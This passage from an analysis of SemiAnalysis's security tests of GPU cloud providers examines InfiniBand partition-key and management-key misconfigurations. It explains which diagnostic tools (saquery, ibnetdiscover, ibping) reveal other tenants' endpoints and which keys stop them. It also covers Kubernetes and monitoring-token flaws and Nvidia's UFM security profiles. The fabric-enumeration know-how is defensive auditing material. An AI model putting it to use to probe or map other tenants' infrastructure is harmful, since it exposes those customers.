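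The sample isn't typical either, because providers knew they were being rated. In 2025, SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria in advance, and some providers patched critical vulnerabilities they had just learned about from its outreach. Ordinary customers might have received worse clusters. But a provider hurrying to supply a test cluster may also skip steps it would complete for a paying customer. One provider said it had done so in 2026.

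SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the results. It sells GPU market research, put part of the August report behind a paywall and used the report to promote its ratings and free audit tool. Providers also have an interest. CoreWeave advertises its top rating, while stating that SemiAnalysis prepared the rating independently. An alarming report draws attention to the ratings, which is a reason for caution about its general claims, including its title. The two InfiniBand cases are more credible because the team specifies the tools, the keys and the number of machines it saw.

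### A list of 532 endpoints

On one cluster, the testers' machines had the partition keys 0xA601 and 0xFFFF. The top bit of 0xA601 is 1 and the other 15 bits are 0x2601, so the machines were full members of partition 0x2601. The key 0xFFFF also made them full members of the default partition.

The testers ran `saquery`, which queries the subnet administrator, and got back 532 host names and endpoints. The names identified other customers and internal partitions. At eight adapters per server, 532 endpoints would be about 66 servers, though the list may have included other equipment. The testers stopped there and told the provider to delete the default key and change the SA_Key.

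The provider had made two mistakes with different effects. Full membership of the default partition let the testers' machines send data packets to any other port in that partition. Full members can also talk to limited members, so one tenant with full membership (0xFFFF) is enough to expose the others even if the provider has correctly limited them, at least where their programs use the default partition.

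The list of names came from the other mistake. Limited members can also query the subnet administrator, and Nvidia's *InfiniBand Network*, part of a driver manual, confirms that hosts use the default partition for this traffic. Making the testers' machines limited members would have blocked their packets to other customers without shortening the list. To shorten it, the provider had to restrict what the subnet administrator returns to untrusted machines. The advice to change the SA_Key suggests that the fabric still used a default value that the tool already had.

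Deleting the default partition key from tenants' ports would presumably have solved both problems, but tenants' machines would also have lost legitimate services such as path lookup. Nvidia and Oracle instead keep tenants in the default partition as limited members and restrict their queries.

### Eighty visible nodes and four that couldn't communicate

On another cluster, the testers had four servers and could see 80 nodes on the fabric. Yet `ibping`, which checks whether two InfiniBand machines can reach each other, failed between their own servers.

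Nanos and colleagues write that the servers were full members of an isolated partition, 0x7001, and of the default partition, 0x7FFF. This doesn't fit the keys as printed. The top bit of both keys is 0, which means limited membership, and the matching rule requires at least one full member. For two of the testers' servers, both using 0x7001, the rule gives

$$m(\mathtt{0x7001}) + m(\mathtt{0x7001}) = 0 + 0 < 1$$

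so the packet is dropped. The same happens with 0x7FFF. There are at least three ways to read the description:

| What each server's key table contained | Could the four servers communicate? | Could they send data to other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| 0x7001 and 0x7FFF, exactly as printed | No | Only to full members of the default partition |
| 0xF001 and 0xFFFF, with full membership recorded separately | Yes, so something else made `ibping` fail | Yes, to every node in the default partition |
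| 0x7001 and 0xFFFF | Only through the default partition | Yes, to every node in the default partition |

If the printed keys are exact, they fully explain the failure. The provider would have put the servers in the right partition but with the wrong membership type, perhaps by forgetting to specify one.

But people often write a partition's number without the top bit and give the membership type separately. Nvidia's *Skyway Multi-PKEY Configuration With Traffic Isolation* does this in a sample file, which defines the default partition as 0x7FFF and then makes its members full. If Nanos and colleagues did the same, the stored keys were 0xF001 and 0xFFFF, and the servers should have been able to communicate. Something else would then have caused the failure, such as a switch port whose table lacked the key. The team printed the keys from the 532-endpoint cluster with their top bits, which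 slightly favours reading the keys here exactly as printed.

With the keys exactly as printed, the servers could see other machines but couldn't send data to most of them. With 0xFFFF, they could have sent packets to all of them, which would be a more serious fault. The raw key table from one of the four servers would show which keys they had.

### Which key stops which tool

Nanos and colleagues present the 80-node case as an example of a wrong partition configuration breaking both isolation and normal operation. The partitions may be why the four servers couldn't communicate, but they aren't why the testers could see the other nodes, because the testers' tools send subnet management packets, which are exempt from partition checks. The nodes were more likely visible because the provider had set no management key (M_Key).

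| Tool | What it sends | Do partition keys restrict it? | What the provider needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `saquery` | Requests to the subnet administrator | Only if the port isn't in the default partition at all | A secret SA_Key and the enhanced trust model |
| `ibnetdiscover`, `ibhosts` | Subnet management packets | No | An M_Key at protection level 2, or a locked SMP firewall |
| `ibdiagnet` | Subnet management packets and Nvidia's diagnostic commands | Not the subnet management packets | An M_Key for the first kind and a VS_Key for the second |
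| `ibping` | Management packets from one host to another | Yes | Partition keys, which should still allow it between a tenant's own servers |

Correcting only the partitions in the 80-node case would therefore get `ibping` working but leave the other machines visible. In the 532-endpoint case, the subnet administrator would still answer the same query if the provider set only an M_Key.

The November 2025 report blamed partition keys for the extra endpoints its team saw but didn't specify the tools they used. If they used `ibnetdiscover`, correct partitions wouldn't have hidden those endpoints, so the partition keys may not have been at fault. The report did warn that partition keys are insufficient on their own.

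The missing M_Key probably left the 80-node fabric open to changes as well. The discovery tools worked, so the adapters weren't blocking subnet management packets, and without an M_Key the other devices had no check that would reject a command to rewrite their partition tables. Nanos and colleagues don't report trying such a command.

A customer can run the same tools on its own cluster. The discovery tools and `saquery` shouldn't reveal other customers' machines, and `ibping` should work between the customer's own servers. SemiAnalysis's free audit tool isn't a substitute, since it mainly compares software versions with a list of known vulnerabilities and could pass a cluster with no M_Key set.

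### Machine names, but not memory

In both InfiniBand cases, the testers obtained the names of other machines or a view of the fabric's layout. They didn't read another tenant's memory over RDMA, and they don't report sending data to another tenant's adapter or changing the fabric's configuration. To read memory, they would also have needed a queue pair to attack and a valid memory key.

Names and layout are still useful to tenant B. Host names can reveal who the other customers are and roughly how much they rent. Discovery tools can also return GUIDs, which B would need to impersonate one of A's adapters.

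CoreWeave's *InfiniBand Labels* describes labels for the fabric, the rack and a larger group called a superpod. Customers can use these labels to place related work on nearby servers. Disclosing this part of the fabric's layout isn't a leak, because customers need the information about their own servers to train efficiently, though they don't need the names of other customers' servers.

The most serious attack in the August report didn't use RDMA. One provider let tenants share physical servers and separated them with vCluster, which gives each tenant a virtual Kubernetes cluster. vCluster's documentation advises against sharing servers this way. The installed software was more than two years out of date, and the network rules didn't block traffic between tenants by default. The kubelet, the program that manages containers on each server, was reachable from the internet.

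The testers identified three possible ways to steal credentials and run code in another tenant's environment. Perfect isolation on the RDMA fabric would not have prevented any of them. The testers built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second tenant that the provider had set up for them. One of the real tenants on the same infrastructure sold access to AI models, so an attacker might have read its users' prompts or altered the replies.

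At another provider, the team found that their monitoring dashboard used an access token that could read every tenant's metrics, including live GPU use, NVLink traffic and project names. The tenants included banks and a national intelligence agency. With such a token, tenant B could have seen when A was training more easily than by timing packets at a shared switch, even if A had a fabric to itself.

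On the 80-node cluster, the provider's infrastructure key gave passwordless root access to every server. Anyone who stole that key could have logged in to tenant A's machines regardless of what the partition tables contained.

### Providers' responses

The provider that exposed the intelligence agency's information fixed the problem within a week, and the testers verified the fix. The provider with the Kubernetes flaws needed several reminders and took a few months to fix them. It mainly had to upgrade vCluster and follow the vendor's recommendations.

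The provider of the 80-node cluster said it hadn't finished commissioning the cluster and had left out the M_Key in its rush to hand over the machines. If no customers were using the fabric yet, the mistake exposed nobody. But the provider gave an outsider root access before turning on one of the main protections, and the same could happen in a rushed delivery to a paying customer.

After SemiAnalysis published findings in April 2026 from its 2025 tests, one provider's marketing team asked it twice to remove or rephrase a sentence about visible endpoints. The team said the wording could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the sentence but corrected the test date from December to November.

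SemiAnalysis had good reason to keep an accurate finding, since customers may want to know that a provider once exposed its tenants. But if the keys had been fixed for months, customers needed to know that too. The reviews of FPT and Ori don't mention a fix. The August report doesn't name the provider that objected or say whether it was the one with 532 endpoints. If it was, that case dates from 2025 and isn't evidence about the fabric in 2026.

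Keeping adapters up to date may be a more lasting problem than any single misconfiguration. Only a few of the tested neoclouds automatically monitored security bulletins, and most of the others patched monthly or less often. One unnamed provider failed the check for adapter firmware, and that failure is particularly risky where tenants share an adapter through virtual functions.

### Nvidia's security profiles

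In November 2025, Nanos and colleagues partly blamed Nvidia. They thought poor documentation had left the industry short of people who understood InfiniBand, and that Nvidia hadn't explained how to verify a configuration. They urged the company to audit every GPU cloud that used InfiniBand.

The UFM security profiles that Nvidia announced in June 2026 address some of this. Operators can choose among three:

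| | General | Bare Metal Cloud | Secured Bare Metal Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | One tenant | Several tenants | Several tenants, with stricter security |
| Isolation with partition keys | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Random M_Keys, SA_Key, SM_Key, VS_Keys and other management keys | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Enhanced trust model for all subnet administrator commands | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
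| List of allowed GUIDs | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Limits on management traffic | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

Judging by this list, only the secured profile would have prevented both of SemiAnalysis's InfiniBand findings. It sets the M_Keys that were missing from the 80-node cluster and restricts queries like the one that returned 532 endpoints. Nvidia lists only partition keys for the Bare Metal Cloud profile, and they don't stop discovery tools or `saquery`. An operator could reasonably assume from that profile's name that it was enough for bare-metal tenants.

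Even the secured profile leaves several jobs to the operator:

- **Assigning adapters to tenants.** If the provider's records put B1 in A's partition, the profile will enforce the mistake.
- **Locking the adapters.** Operators still have to turn on the SMP firewall on each tenant's server, as Nvidia's practical guidelines describe, and lock it with Secure Host.
- **Tying GUIDs to cables.** Nvidia doesn't list the static topology file as part of the profile. A list of allowed GUIDs wouldn't stop B from using a copy of A2's.
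- **Protecting the management server.** In its guide to partitions for bare-metal clouds, Nvidia says that their guarantees depend on a properly hardened UFM and subnet manager.

Nvidia also introduced an automated check, Continuous Security Verification. It analyses the configuration and logs, gives the fabric a security health score and suggests how to fix any problems. But in Nvidia's walkthrough, the operator starts the check by hand and chooses whether to include partition settings. An operator who left those out could miss a tenant with full membership of the default partition.

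The profiles came out partway through SemiAnalysis's 2026 tests, and the August report doesn't say whether any of the tested clusters used them. Nobody seems to have published a test of a fabric with the secured profile turned on. The health score would be useful for a customer to request, but it comes from the provider's side of the fabric. A customer should also run the discovery tools from its own servers to find any setting that the provider configured but never applied.
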